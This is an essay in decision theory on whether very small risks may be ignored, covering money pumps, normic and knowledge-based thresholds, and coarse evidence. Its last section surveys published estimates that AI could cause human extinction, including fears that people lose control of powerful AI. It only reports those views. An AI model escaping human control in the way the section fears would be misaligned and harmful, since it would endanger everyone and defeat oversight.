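Suppose a town is choosing between two flood plans. If there is a flood, the first plan has a one in three chance of saving ten people, and the second is certain to save one. For a flood, the town prefers the first plan because it saves more than three people on average. But the chance of a flood is only two in a million. If t is one in a million, the first plan's chance of saving anyone is below the threshold, at two in three million, so the town ignores that chance. The second plan's chance is two in a million, which is above the threshold. The town therefore chooses the second plan, although it would want the first if a flood came.

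This choice violates *Independence*, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. If one prospect is better than another, then a chance of the first is better than an equal chance of the second, as long as the alternative is the same in both cases. Let XpZ be the prospect of getting X with probability p and Z otherwise, and let ≻ mean "is better than". Then:

If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every probability p greater than 0.

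Thresholds conflict with Independence because mixing X with Z multiplies the probability of each of X's outcomes by p. If p is small enough, the probability of an outcome that counted before the mixing falls below t. Kosonen shows that naive, lexical, state, stochastic and tail discounting all violate Independence in cases like the flood.

People also violate Independence for reasons unrelated to thresholds. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. Gustafsson thinks preferences like these are irrational, but many people have them, so a defender of thresholds might not mind giving up Independence.

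### Ignoring a loss of any size

Kosonen's main example is harder to accept. It uses stochastic discounting, which looks at the chance of doing at least as well or as badly as a given result, with t at 0.02. There are three prospects:

- A gives nothing for certain.
- B gives an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000.
- C gives $1 for certain.

A scores 0 and B scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −499,999.5, so A is much better. We can then mix each of them with C to get two new options. One gives a 2% chance of A, the other gives a 2% chance of B, and both give a 98% chance of C.

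| Prospect | State 1 (probability 0.01) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.98) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with probability 0.02, otherwise C | $0 | $0 | $1 | 0.98 |
| B with probability 0.02, otherwise C | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | 0.99 |

The mixture with B now ranks higher. Its chance of losing $1,000,000 is 1%, which is below t, so only its 99% chance of gaining $1 counts. The ranking would be the same if the loss were a trillion dollars. Tail discounting also gives this ranking if t is 0.01, with scores of about 0.99 and 1.

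The same thing can happen with a realistic threshold and with lives instead of dollars. Suppose a railway bridge has a one in a million chance of being damaged before a given train arrives, and an alarm that rings if it is. If the train crosses a damaged bridge, the bridge has an even chance of collapsing and killing all 500 passengers. If the train stops, they will be late. Arriving on time is worth $20 to each of them, or $10,000 in total.

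If the threshold t is one in a million, the driver should stop when the alarm rings, because an even chance of disaster is far above t. But the company may have to choose a policy beforehand. If trains always cross, the chance of disaster on this trip is one in two million, so the company ignores it. Always crossing also makes the train slightly more likely to arrive on time, which is worth half a cent. The company therefore prefers always crossing, even though the risk, counted in full at $6 million a death, is an expected loss of $1,500.

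### The money pump, node by node

A *money pump* is a series of offers that exploits the structure of someone's preferences. Gustafsson imagines a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he has his original contract and $60 less. Pairwise state discounting can produce circular preferences like these, as can discounting on one side of Cibinel's dilemma. According to *Money Pump with Foresight*, people can stop the standard pump by looking ahead, but not one with a persistent exploiter.

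Kosonen's pump, which she takes from Gustafsson, also works on people who look ahead. The victim starts with the mixture of B and C, where an event with a 2% chance of happening determines which of the two she gets.

1. At the first node, a trader offers to swap her mixture for one that is identical except that it pays one cent less whatever happens. If she accepts, there are no more offers.
2. If she refuses and the event doesn't happen, she gets C.
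3. If she refuses and the event happens, she has B. At the second node, the trader offers to swap B for A at no charge.

She works backward. At the second node she would accept A, because getting nothing is better than an even chance of losing $1,000,000. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with the mixture of A and C, which scores 0.98. Accepting it would give her a 99% chance of gaining 99 cents, which scores 0.9801, so she pays the cent.

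| Plan | Event happens and B would lose (0.01) | Event happens and B would win (0.01) | Event doesn't happen (0.98) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer | −$1,000,000.01 | $0.99 | $0.99 | 0.9801 |
| Refuse both offers | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | 0.99 |
| Refuse the first offer, accept the second | $0 | $0 | $1 | 0.98 |

In every state, she ends up one cent worse off than if she had refused both offers. She has also paid to lose the opportunity to swap B for A. Someone who maximized expected money would follow the third plan, which is worth 98 cents on average. Each of the other plans has an expected loss of about $10,000.

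The railway company is in the same position. It wants trains to cross whatever happens, but it knows that a driver who hears the alarm will stop. It would therefore pay an electrician a fifth of a cent to disconnect the alarm, even though its drivers could ignore the alarm for free.

With a threshold this low, the sums lost are trivial, but the more serious problem is that the company wants to disconnect the alarm at all.

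One version of discounting, which measures gains and losses from what the victim already has, sometimes avoids the sure loss. If she starts with the mixture of B and C, she will rank the mixture with A higher and refuse the first offer. But Kosonen points out that this doesn't help if the trader offers her the mixture of B and C instead of letting her start with it.

### Resolute choice

The best-known way to avoid the sure loss is *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan unless something unexpected happens. The victim could decide at the start to refuse both offers and then keep B at the second node, even though she would normally prefer A. She would save her cent and follow the plan with the highest score.

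Kosonen replies that this commits her to an indefensible gamble. If the event happens, she has to keep an even chance of losing $1,000,000 when she could get $0 for certain. Even if B gives a 99.5% chance of the loss, the overall probability of the loss is 1.99%, which is still below t, so the best plan still involves keeping B.

A defender could answer that resolute people often do things that would look unreasonable outside their plan. This is a good defense of the woman who wants a certain $1 million but also prefers a one in three chance of $3 million to a two in three chance of $1 million. Sticking to her plan might mean taking an even chance of $3 million over a certain $1 million, which is bold but not crazy. But a resolute train driver would hear the alarm and cross anyway, with an even chance of killing 500 people, because the company made that plan when the danger was below t. Kosonen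 thinks this is unreasonable even for someone resolute, which seems right.

Gustafsson objects to resolute choice more generally. If the victim still prefers A at the second node, keeping B means acting against her own preference. If adopting the plan changes her preference, she avoids the sure loss only by giving up the preferences that the money pump was supposed to discredit.

Nicholas Smith and Monton's advice to evaluate similar choices together doesn't help here either. If she evaluates the two offers together, she will favor refusing both, but she can carry out that plan only by being resolute.

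### Other ways to avoid the trap

Kosonen also considers *myopic choice*, taking whichever option looks best now and ignoring later choices. A myopic victim refuses the first offer because she would rather have the mixture of B and C without paying a cent. If the event happens, she swaps B for A. She avoids this pump, but a trader can run it in reverse. If she starts with the mixture of A and C, she will pay a cent for the mixture of B and C, then swap B for A if the event happens. She ends up with what she had at the start, minus a cent.

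Arif Ahmed proposed *self-regulation* as a way for people with circular preferences to escape exploitation. In Kosonen's adaptation to plans, an agent should avoid, if possible, any option that will lead her to follow a plan she would not choose if all the plans were directly available. Given that choice, the victim would refuse both offers. But accepting the first offer rules that plan out, and refusing it leads her to take A later. Neither option leads to the plan she wants, so the rule gives her no guidance.

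A narrower rule forbids paying for a plan that is available for less. This rules out the first offer, so the victim refuses it and takes A if the event happens. The railway company would likewise leave its alarm connected, and its trains would stop when it rang. These are good results, but the victim ranks the plan she ends up with last of the three. Kosonen thinks it arbitrary to forbid paying the extra cent while allowing something the victim considers worse. The trader could also get around the rule with a slight change in the probabilities, such as adding a one in a trillion chance of an extra dollar, so that accepting the first offer is no longer worse in every state.

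### Does being exploitable show that someone is irrational?

Kosonen and Gustafsson both accept that the victim's first choice may be sensible, given her preferences. She knew she would take A at the second node, so one could argue that refusing both offers was never really possible for her, and that she made no mistake in choosing the better of the two results she could bring about. Kosonen and Gustafsson object to the preferences themselves, which stop her from carrying out the better plan.

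Another defense compares a person's choices at different times to those of different people in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each be rational and still do badly together. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) discusses philosophers who think rationality applies only to each moment separately, so a sequence of choices can be bad even if each choice is rational.

But the problem remains when there is only one choice and no exploiter. Suppose the victim can lock in her second choice at the start, before she knows whether the event will happen. Kosonen points out that she would lock in B. The railway company would similarly disconnect its alarm if it could do so for free. Both would refuse free information.

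Kosonen acknowledges the possible reply that calling this irrational just assumes the mixture with A is better. A company that sincerely thinks a one in two million chance of 500 deaths counts for nothing has no reason to keep the alarm. Yet it also thinks the train should stop if the alarm rings. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who imagines a friend who shares your values and initial beliefs but has more information. Surely, he says, you should follow the friend's advice. A driver who has heard the alarm is in that friend's position, but the company would pay to keep him from hearing it.

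### Money pumps against unbounded utility

People who count every probability in full can face money pumps too, if they see no limit to how good an outcome can be. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last. She has a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, which is worth more to her than any finite sum. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket to a separate but identical game in exchange for hers. Lin pays $50 for a ride to meet him. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. She would rather have her own unplayed ticket than $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won.

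Looking ahead would save Lin from that trip, but not from a loss in another version, where the stranger is coming to see her. He will tell her what her ticket has won, then offer her his unplayed ticket in exchange for hers plus $100. She knows she will accept, because whatever she has won will be a finite sum. So, like the railway company, she pays to avoid learning something. She spends $50 to cancel the meeting, although she could have met him and kept her ticket for free.

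Lin's preferences satisfy Independence when a mixture has finitely many parts, but violate a version of it that allows infinitely many. Someone who sets the threshold t at one in a million would avoid both of Lin's mistakes, since an unplayed ticket would be worth less than $100 to her. But Lin makes those mistakes only because there are infinitely many possible prizes, whereas Kosonen's money pump needs only a few possible outcomes and two choices.

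The comparison therefore doesn't clearly favor unbounded expected utility over thresholds, but it does favor a limit on utility. Russell and Isaacs show that such a limit is enough to avoid Lin's problem. Kosonen's pump also doesn't work on people who maximize expected utility, because they satisfy ordinary Independence.

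## Thresholds set by normality, knowledge or evidence instead of probability

Many problems with the thresholds discussed so far arise because they are probabilities. Small probabilities can add up to a large one, and new information can raise a possibility's probability from below t to above it. Some philosophers therefore still hold that people may ignore certain risks, but use normality, knowledge or evidence instead of a small probability to decide which ones.

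### Risks that would need explaining

In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) define *normic risk*, which depends on how abnormal an event would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or roadworks. An event can also be rare without being abnormal. A poker player who loses with three of a kind to a better hand is unlucky, but her loss needs no special explanation.

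Martin Smith builds normic risk into decision theory in three steps:

1. Rank each possible outcome of an act by how much explanation it would need. The most normal outcomes get 0, the next most normal get 1, and so on.
2. Choose a cutoff rank and set aside every outcome above it.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, then calculate expected utility.

People may therefore ignore abnormal outcomes and weight the rest by their probability. Smith again permits this without requiring it, so people may also maximize ordinary expected utility.

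Suppose a pharmacist can buy a pill from either of two suppliers, and either pill has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. The first supplier's batch of 100 million pills contains one poisoned pill. The second supplier's pill is deadly only if a machine breaks, an inspector misses the damage and a laboratory test fails. For simplicity, suppose each of these failures adds one to the rank. A death costs $6 million, as before.

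| How the pill could kill | Probability | Rank | Cost of the risk at full weight | Cost if ranks above 2 are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the one poisoned pill in the batch | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Three safeguards fail | 1 in 100 million | 3 | 6 cents | $0 |

The first risk has a rank of 0 however large the batch is. This follows from the rule that "A or B" has the lower of the ranks of A and B, because explaining either one is enough. The patient must get some pill, so "the patient gets the first pill, or the second, or the third", and so on, has rank 0. At least one of these outcomes must then have rank 0, and since all are equally normal, they all do.

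*Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (Smith 2026) supports the distinction with two cases from Duncan Pritchard. One bomb in a crowded place will explode if a particular set of numbers comes up in a fair lottery. Another will explode if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the King spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in his next public speech. Pritchard thinks we should prefer the second bomb, even if both are equally likely to explode.

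People may prefer the second bomb because they don't believe it is equally likely to explode. Pritchard put the probability at one in 14 million, but Ebert and colleagues argued that this was too high for the second bomb. Smith responds by imagining a larger lottery. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, add that the preference remains when people know the probabilities are equal. Even so, if a great many cities had bombs of each kind, about as many people would die from one kind as from the other, so someone who cares about how many people die has no reason to prefer the second kind.

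The distinction is more plausible as an account of how people may treat each other. In the revolver lottery, Smith thinks that anyone who pulls the trigger wrongs the victim even if the gun doesn't fire, and that a bystander may use force to prevent it. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) uses the same distinction to explain our right not to be put at risk of harm by others.

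But if a fair lottery can never be negligible, some of the problems that thresholds were meant to solve return. In the St. Petersburg game, every sequence of flips is as normal as any other, so the player must count every prize, and the game again has infinite expected value. Someone who gives life priority over headaches may offer a friend the second supplier's painkiller but not the first's, even if the batch contains 10^30 pills. Hirvelä and Paterson also note that a given uranium atom has roughly a one in 4.5 billion chance of decaying in the next year, and that its decay would need no explanation. Anyone who gives life this priority would again be paralyzed by acts that could kill through pure chance, however small the chance.

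### Dividing a risk and adding risks up

Smith's theory handles the division of a risk into smaller ones better than most probability thresholds do. If "blue or brown asbestos" has a low enough rank to count, at least one of the two colors must have the same rank, so the homeowner can't ignore both. The same holds for the boiler's hours and the machine's two million possible victims.

A finer description can still make a difference. If brown asbestos would be normal in the area and blue would not, distinguishing them lets the homeowner ignore the blue kind. But Smith proves that at some level of detail, no outcome combines possibilities of different ranks, and further detail makes no difference.

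The rule that prevents division also prevents separate risks from adding up. Smith describes a damaged building with 20 supports under its roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Workers have tested every support carefully, so any failure would be abnormal. Suppose each support has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of a collapse is then about 18%, but a collapse has the same rank as a single failure, so someone deciding whether to live there may ignore the risk of collapse.

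The problem is worse for the delivery firm's drones. If a fatal crash always requires an abnormal fault, so does "at least one fatal crash in ten million flights", and the firm may ignore a 99.3% chance of killing somebody. Yet after ten million flights, the absence of any crash would seem to need explaining. The ranking also changes abruptly. If the firm learns for certain that one flight will kill someone, and nothing distinguishes the flights beforehand, every flight's risk has rank 0 and counts. A change from 99.3% to 100% should not matter so much.

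Smith considers choosing a stricter cutoff for the roof, but admits that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason, and leaves the problem open. He also rejects a mixed rule that lets people ignore an outcome only if it is both abnormal and improbable, because they could meet the second condition by dividing the outcome finely enough. This objection is weaker if the second condition applies to the total probability of everything they ignore. The 18% chance of a collapse would then count however finely they divided it. But this rule brings back a probability threshold and the question of where to set it.

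Hirvelä and Paterson think normic risk is the wrong notion of risk because normic risks don't add up. Suppose one man will owe a hamburger if a die lands on six, and another will owe one if it lands on five or six. The second is at greater risk of losing his bet, but their normic risks are equal. Smith's decision theory handles this case because it counts both results and weights them by probability. It can't do the same for the roof, because it excludes that risk before considering probabilities. In his 2026 paper, Smith extends the normic scale to cover events whose *absence* would need explaining, such as rain when someone can hear drops on the window. This lets him rank certain death as a greater risk than a fair lottery for death, but it doesn't change which risks are abnormal enough to ignore. He regards the failure of normic risks to add up as, in one sense, integral to the theory.

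On Hirvelä and Paterson's own theory, the risk of an event depends on how many possible worlds contain it and how similar those worlds are to the actual one. Risks of this kind do add up. Hirvelä and Paterson treat ignoring small risks as a practical shortcut, as when a law firm checks only some of the known risks of taking on a client because checking them all would be too much work. Their view is close to Adler's and gives the ignored risks no special status.

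### Three objections to the normic theory

Lundgren and Stefánsson's first objection is that the normic theory violates statewise dominance. In their example, one act yields 1 unit of utility in each of three states, while another yields 1 in the first two and −1 in the third. If the third state is abnormal enough to ignore, the acts count as equally good, although the first is better. Smith (*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*) says one could accept this, since anyone who may ignore the third state may treat the acts as equivalent. He also suggests using ordinary expected utility to break ties.

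The tiebreaker works better here than it did in the ferry case. On Smith's theory, once the coordinator has described the weather in enough detail, she ignores the same abnormal states whichever plans she is comparing. The dominant plan therefore does at least as well in the states she considers, and if the plans tie there, the tiebreaker selects the dominant one. But as with other tiebreakers, she will forgo a precaution against an abnormal death if it costs even one cent.

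The theory also allows the kind of change of mind that money pumps exploit. Suppose a chemical plant explodes only if its main valve and its backup valve both stick, and that each failure adds one to the rank. With a cutoff of 1, managers must consider a single failure but may ignore a double one. Before anything fails, they would therefore prefer workers to stay even if the main valve sticks, because evacuating would lose a day's production. But once an alarm tells the workers that the main valve has stuck, an explosion needs only one more failure, so they must consider it and will leave. The managers could then have a reason to pay to disconnect the alarm. They can avoid this by maximizing ordinary expected utility from the start, which Smith also permits, but then they aren't ignoring any possibility.

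Lundgren and Stefánsson's second objection is that a normality threshold would let people ignore dangers that are easy to deal with. Diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, for example, are physiologically abnormal but have effective treatments. Smith replies that the test is whether the illness would need explaining *given the evidence*, and a patient's symptoms can make the disease less surprising than its absence. Lyme disease may have no symptoms early on, but Smith thinks someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility that he has it when booking a trip abroad.

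That seems right about the trip, but the objection concerned cheap precautions. Suppose a harmless ten-cent test would detect the disease in time to prevent lasting damage, and is worth $5 on average to somebody without symptoms. On Smith's theory, this person may take the test, but he may also refuse it because the disease would be abnormal. His lack of symptoms explains why the disease has a high rank, but not why he may refuse a test worth far more than it costs.

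The third objection concerns severity. Building materials can release radon, a radioactive gas, usually in minute amounts. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that very high levels would count as abnormal and so negligible, although they are the most dangerous. Smith answers that a high level wouldn't need explaining just because we knew the average, but it would if a thorough test had found no radioactivity. This is a good reply about radon, but it means statistics alone, however reassuring, may never make a risk negligible.

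Smith accepts that some extreme possibilities are negligible. In a case from Dylan Balfour, a shopper chooses between two grocery stores. Driving to the nearer one carries a slightly higher chance of hitting a car carrying an envoy, which could derail urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore this risk and choose by distance and price. If the war would kill eight billion people and each death is valued at $6 million, an extra chance of one in 10^15 has an expected cost of $48, which could outweigh the savings on a week's groceries. At one in 10^18, the expected cost is about five cents. Expected utility therefore gives an odd answer only if the chance is high enough, and nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell.

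It is hard to say what would be normal when a danger is unprecedented. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a microbe unlike any that has existed, and some biologists fear that it will destroy the world's crops. Either the crops will survive or they won't, so at least one result must have rank 0. If no evidence makes either the expected result, both have rank 0, and the laboratory has to consider the disaster however improbable it is. By the standard of Smith's reply about radon, the laboratory could ignore the disaster only after something like a thorough test. It might answer that the disaster would take a long chain of accidents, each needing its own explanation. The laboratory and the biologists would then disagree about ranks, with no past frequencies to help settle the matter.

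### Setting aside what one knows will not happen

Another proposal is to set aside everything one knows to be false, then maximize expected utility. Kosonen calls this Knowledge-Based Discounting. The mugger's victim plausibly knows that he will not keep his promise, so on this view she should not pay him.

It is less clear what people know about fair lotteries. Many philosophers think that a ticket holder doesn't know she will lose, however poor her odds. Kosonen points out that if they are right, the proposal can't avoid fanaticism in every case, because the St. Petersburg game is a lottery. If people can know that a ticket will lose, some probability, perhaps vague and dependent on context, must be high enough for knowledge.

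Kosonen shows that someone who can know such things is open to a money pump. Suppose a lottery draws seven numbers from 40. A woman holds ticket B, which pays $1,000 if she guesses at least five correctly. Ticket A, with the same guesses, pays $100 million if she guesses all seven. Suppose also that she can know something won't happen only if its chance is below one in a million.

| | Before the draw | After she learns that she has at least five right |
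|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins | 1 in 18.6 million | 1 in 11,320 |
| Does she know that A will lose? | Yes | No |
| Value of A to her | $0 | About $8,800 |
| Chance that B wins | 1 in 1,647 | Certain |
| Value of B to her | About 61 cents | $1,000 |

A trader will offer her A in exchange for B if she has at least five numbers right. She knows beforehand that she would accept, since A would then be worth more to her. But she also "knows" that A will lose, so the swap would replace a ticket worth 61 cents with a worthless one. She therefore pays 50 cents to stop the trader from making the offer, although she could have kept B for free by refusing it. If she had counted every chance in full, she would have welcomed the offer, since A's expected value before the draw is $5.36.

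The problem arises because the woman knows that A will lose, but doesn't know that she won't learn something that would destroy this knowledge. Kosonen notes that accepting the *KK principle*, on which anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, might avoid this problem. On this view, the woman can't know that A will lose while being unsure whether she will keep that knowledge. Either she doesn't know that A will lose, so A has some value from the start, or she also knows that she won't get five numbers right, so neither ticket has any value.

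The second option is hard to accept. If she hears her results one number at a time, she might first learn that she has at least four right, which would leave about a one in 18 chance of five or more. So to know that she won't get five, she would have to know that she won't get four, even though her chance of getting four is one in 92. By the same reasoning, she would have to know that she won't get three, even though her chance of getting three is about one in 11. A more sensible answer is that she never knew A would lose, but then the proposal no longer lets her ignore small chances in lotteries.

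Dividing a risk leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, a machine is certain to kill one of two million people. If its operator knew of each survivor that they would survive, he could work out who would die. He can't, and his evidence about each person is the same, so he doesn't know that any particular person will survive. If a small enough chance of death were enough for him to know that a given person will survive, he could set aside each person's death separately and would have ruled out every possible outcome. Knowledge-based discounting therefore avoids this problem only if high probability alone is not enough for knowledge.

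When a risk doesn't come from a lottery, whether it can be ignored depends on what people can know about the future. The driver may know, in the everyday sense, that she will reach the library without killing anyone. But the man with the revolver said he knew it was empty, and still objected when somebody pointed it at his head. If she no longer knows this when the stakes are high enough, the driver may have to consider the pedestrian's death. If she still knows it however high the stakes are, she could accept a bet that kills a billion people if she is wrong and pays her one cent if she is right.

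The proposal may not permit people to ignore the danger from the laboratory's microbe. They can rule out the mugger's magic because it conflicts with much that they know. But they may know nothing that rules out a disaster from a new organism, and the lack of past disasters is no evidence of safety when nobody has ever released such an organism. Someone may insist that he knows the microbe is safe, but if he is wrong, he never knew it, so the proposal never permitted him to ignore the danger.

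### Evidence too coarse to tell small from zero

Hayley Clatterbuck, writing for Rethink Priorities, distinguishes probabilities that are known chances from those that reflect ignorance. At a well-run casino, a gambler knows that a roulette wheel has an 18 in 38 chance of landing on red, or about 47%. At an unfamiliar casino, the gambler may think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or to always land on black. The gambler's probability for red is then about 24%, which partly reflects ignorance of the wheel. Clatterbuck thinks the objections to thresholds are strongest when a small probability is a known chance. When it reflects ignorance, she thinks people may sometimes have good reason to round it down to zero.

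Clatterbuck compares evidence to a ruler marked only in whole centimeters. A carpenter can use it to tell that a board is roughly 10.5 centimeters wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. If the evidence can't distinguish a probability of 0.50001 from 0.5, people need not treat the two differently when making decisions. She applies the same reasoning to 0.00001 and zero.

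This lets her answer the charge of arbitrariness, because the evidence sets the threshold and nobody has to pick a number such as one in a million. The principles of rational choice also stay the same on both sides of the threshold. People should always maximize expected utility, but below the threshold they can't tell which option would do so. Clatterbuck concedes that some arbitrariness remains, because people still have to decide how coarse the evidence must be. If someone is 75% confident that a probability is high enough to matter, it is unclear whether they may round it down.

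It is harder to explain why coarse evidence should favor a probability of zero. In Clatterbuck's version of the asteroid case, the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of saving the Earth is between zero and one in 900 million.

| Chance of success used in the decision | Expected lives saved | Value at $6 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $0 |
| The midpoint, 1 in 1.8 billion | About 4.4 | About $27 million |
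| The top of the range, 1 in 900 million | About 8.9 | About $53 million |

If the missile costs $1 million, it is worth buying at any chance above one in 48 billion, and nearly the whole range is above that. If our evidence is too coarse for us to distinguish one in 1.8 billion from zero, we can't distinguish it from one in 900 million either, so we have no more reason to round down than to round up. The gambler at the unfamiliar casino averaged the possibilities instead of choosing an end of her range, and a defender of rounding down has to explain why we shouldn't do the same with the missile.

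Clatterbuck answers that using a best estimate can lead to fanaticism, and that people may reasonably dislike acting on unknown probabilities. But the first answer is the original argument for thresholds, and the coarseness of the evidence adds nothing to it. The second often favors caution. Someone who dislikes unknown risks will be especially reluctant to expose a pedestrian to one, and would lose her reason for reluctance if she treated the risk as zero.

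Clatterbuck herself says that rounding down in the missile case seems reckless. She thinks the best response draws on Sarah Moss's view that people may act on any probability within their range and may choose it for practical reasons. Underestimating the missile's chance could kill everyone, while overestimating it wastes the price of a missile, so we should act on a higher figure. This gives the right result, but the stakes now determine whether to round down, and the evidence only sets the limits of the range.

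She finds rounding down more acceptable when remote possibilities point in both directions. For example, the missile might have a one in a billion chance of stopping the asteroid and a one in 5 billion chance of being used by a terrorist to steer an asteroid toward the Earth. If nobody can compare such chances, it may be best to leave them all out. But this is a reason to ignore chances because they might cancel out, not because they are small. If these two estimates are right, the chance of stopping the asteroid is greater by four in 5 billion.

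Moss's view also allows people to round down to zero only if zero is in the range. Clatterbuck notes that it often will be, because many events have no chance of happening on any theory that the future is already determined. But if taking such a theory seriously is enough to put zero in the range, people may always round down, however good their evidence, and the threshold would no longer depend on what the evidence can distinguish.

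Another awkward result is that better evidence can make a risk count. If accident records establish that a driver has a one in a billion chance of killing a pedestrian, Clatterbuck's argument doesn't let the driver ignore that risk. But a company that never tests its product might be allowed to ignore an equally great danger. Lundgren and Stefánsson considered the opposite rule, that people may ignore a small probability only when good evidence supports it. That rule at least gives the company a reason to test its product.

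Whether this approach stops people from dismissing a risk by dividing it into small parts depends on where the evidence comes from. Clatterbuck imagines a drive to the grocery store with a one in 100,000 chance of an accident. If the drive is two miles long, dividing that chance by the inch gives about one in 13 billion for each inch. If records establish the total, the driver can calculate each inch's share as precisely as she likes, so she can't ignore it on the grounds that her evidence is too coarse.

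Rounding can mislead people who have evidence only about the parts of a system. Suppose engineers can't tell whether each of a reactor's 1,000 components has no chance of failing this year or a one in 10,000 chance. If they round each chance down to zero, they will conclude that the reactor is safe. But if the failures are independent, the chance that at least one component fails could be as high as 9.5%. As with the repairs to probability thresholds, they can avoid the mistake by considering the range of probabilities for the whole reactor before rounding.

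Evidence about unprecedented dangers is nearly always coarse, so it may seem that people could usually round their probabilities down to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk contrasts failure rates based on long experience of a technical component with experts' estimates for a new type of component, and notes that people's knowledge of unique systems such as the climate is limited. Even 1,000 safe uses of a part can't show that its chance of failing on each use is as low as one in a million, because a part with a three in 1,000 chance would still have about a 5% chance of surviving them all.

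Clatterbuck gives a historical reason for taking unforeseen disasters seriously. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common industrial chemicals, nearly caused potentially catastrophic damage to the ozone layer. Nobody had anticipated this, and scientists discovered it only decades later. A lack of evidence would not have justified assigning it a probability of zero beforehand. Ignorance about the laboratory's microbe may likewise leave a range of probabilities that starts at zero but extends far above one in a million, and rounding down to zero would mean acting on the most reassuring figure in that range.

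## Whether published estimates of AI extinction risk are small enough to ignore

Some AI researchers think future AI systems could kill every human. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad fears, that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon and that people will lose control of it. Nothing like this has ever happened, so the published probabilities are judgments rather than accident rates. They range from exactly zero to 99.99%. Anyone who wants to ignore the danger needs a reason to think the right figure is below the threshold, t. Normally they would also have to say whether t applies to one person's risk or to the chance that somebody dies.

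### When everyone dies together

With extinction, that choice makes no difference, because extinction, like the bursting dam, kills everyone together. The machine that is certain to kill one of two million people puts each of them at only a tiny risk. But if there is a 5% chance of extinction this year, every person has at least a 5% chance of being killed this year, however many people there are. A person's risk may even be higher than 5%, because the same danger could kill her without killing everyone.

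| | Each person's risk | Chance that somebody dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| An additive that gives each of eight billion people a separate one in a billion risk | 1 in a billion | 99.97% | 8 |
| A one in a billion chance of extinction | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| A 5% chance of extinction | 5% | 5% | 400 million |

Two regulators can disagree about whether the additive's risk is negligible if one looks at a single consumer and the other at the whole population. They can't disagree in this way about extinction, because each person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance that it happens. People who ignore small risks therefore avoid the problem of Celebratory Gunfire here, but they also can't call the danger negligible on the grounds that each person bears only a small share of it.

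Long-range estimates of extinction risk overstate the risk to older people, who would die of other causes before most of the period had passed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that everyone will be killed by 2100, spread evenly over the 74 years until then. A child who would otherwise live to 2100 bears the full 5%, while somebody with twenty years left bears about 1.4%. The overstatement is only by a few times, which matters little when most thresholds are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the estimates.

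### What people have estimated

Estimates of AI extinction risk reached a wide public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces the attention to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, which drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said that the risk from present models is low, according to Common Dreams, so his figure concerns systems that don't exist yet. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the ten-year risk at one in three at a summit in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind believes the chance of extinction is at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously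 high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Surveys include people who would not have spoken up on their own. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, worked on their forecasts from June to October. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 AI researchers, and 2,778 responded in 2023, according to the *FAQ* on its surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of one of the group's questions, which 1,321 people answered. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave their estimates before a summit. The most recent expert figures in the table, excluding individuals' estimates, come from the Forecasting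 Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Who answered | When | What they estimated the chance of | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General experts on existential risk in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 4.75%, the highest of any group |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None specified | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
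| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | The same catastrophe | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 1%, 5% and 10% |
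| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
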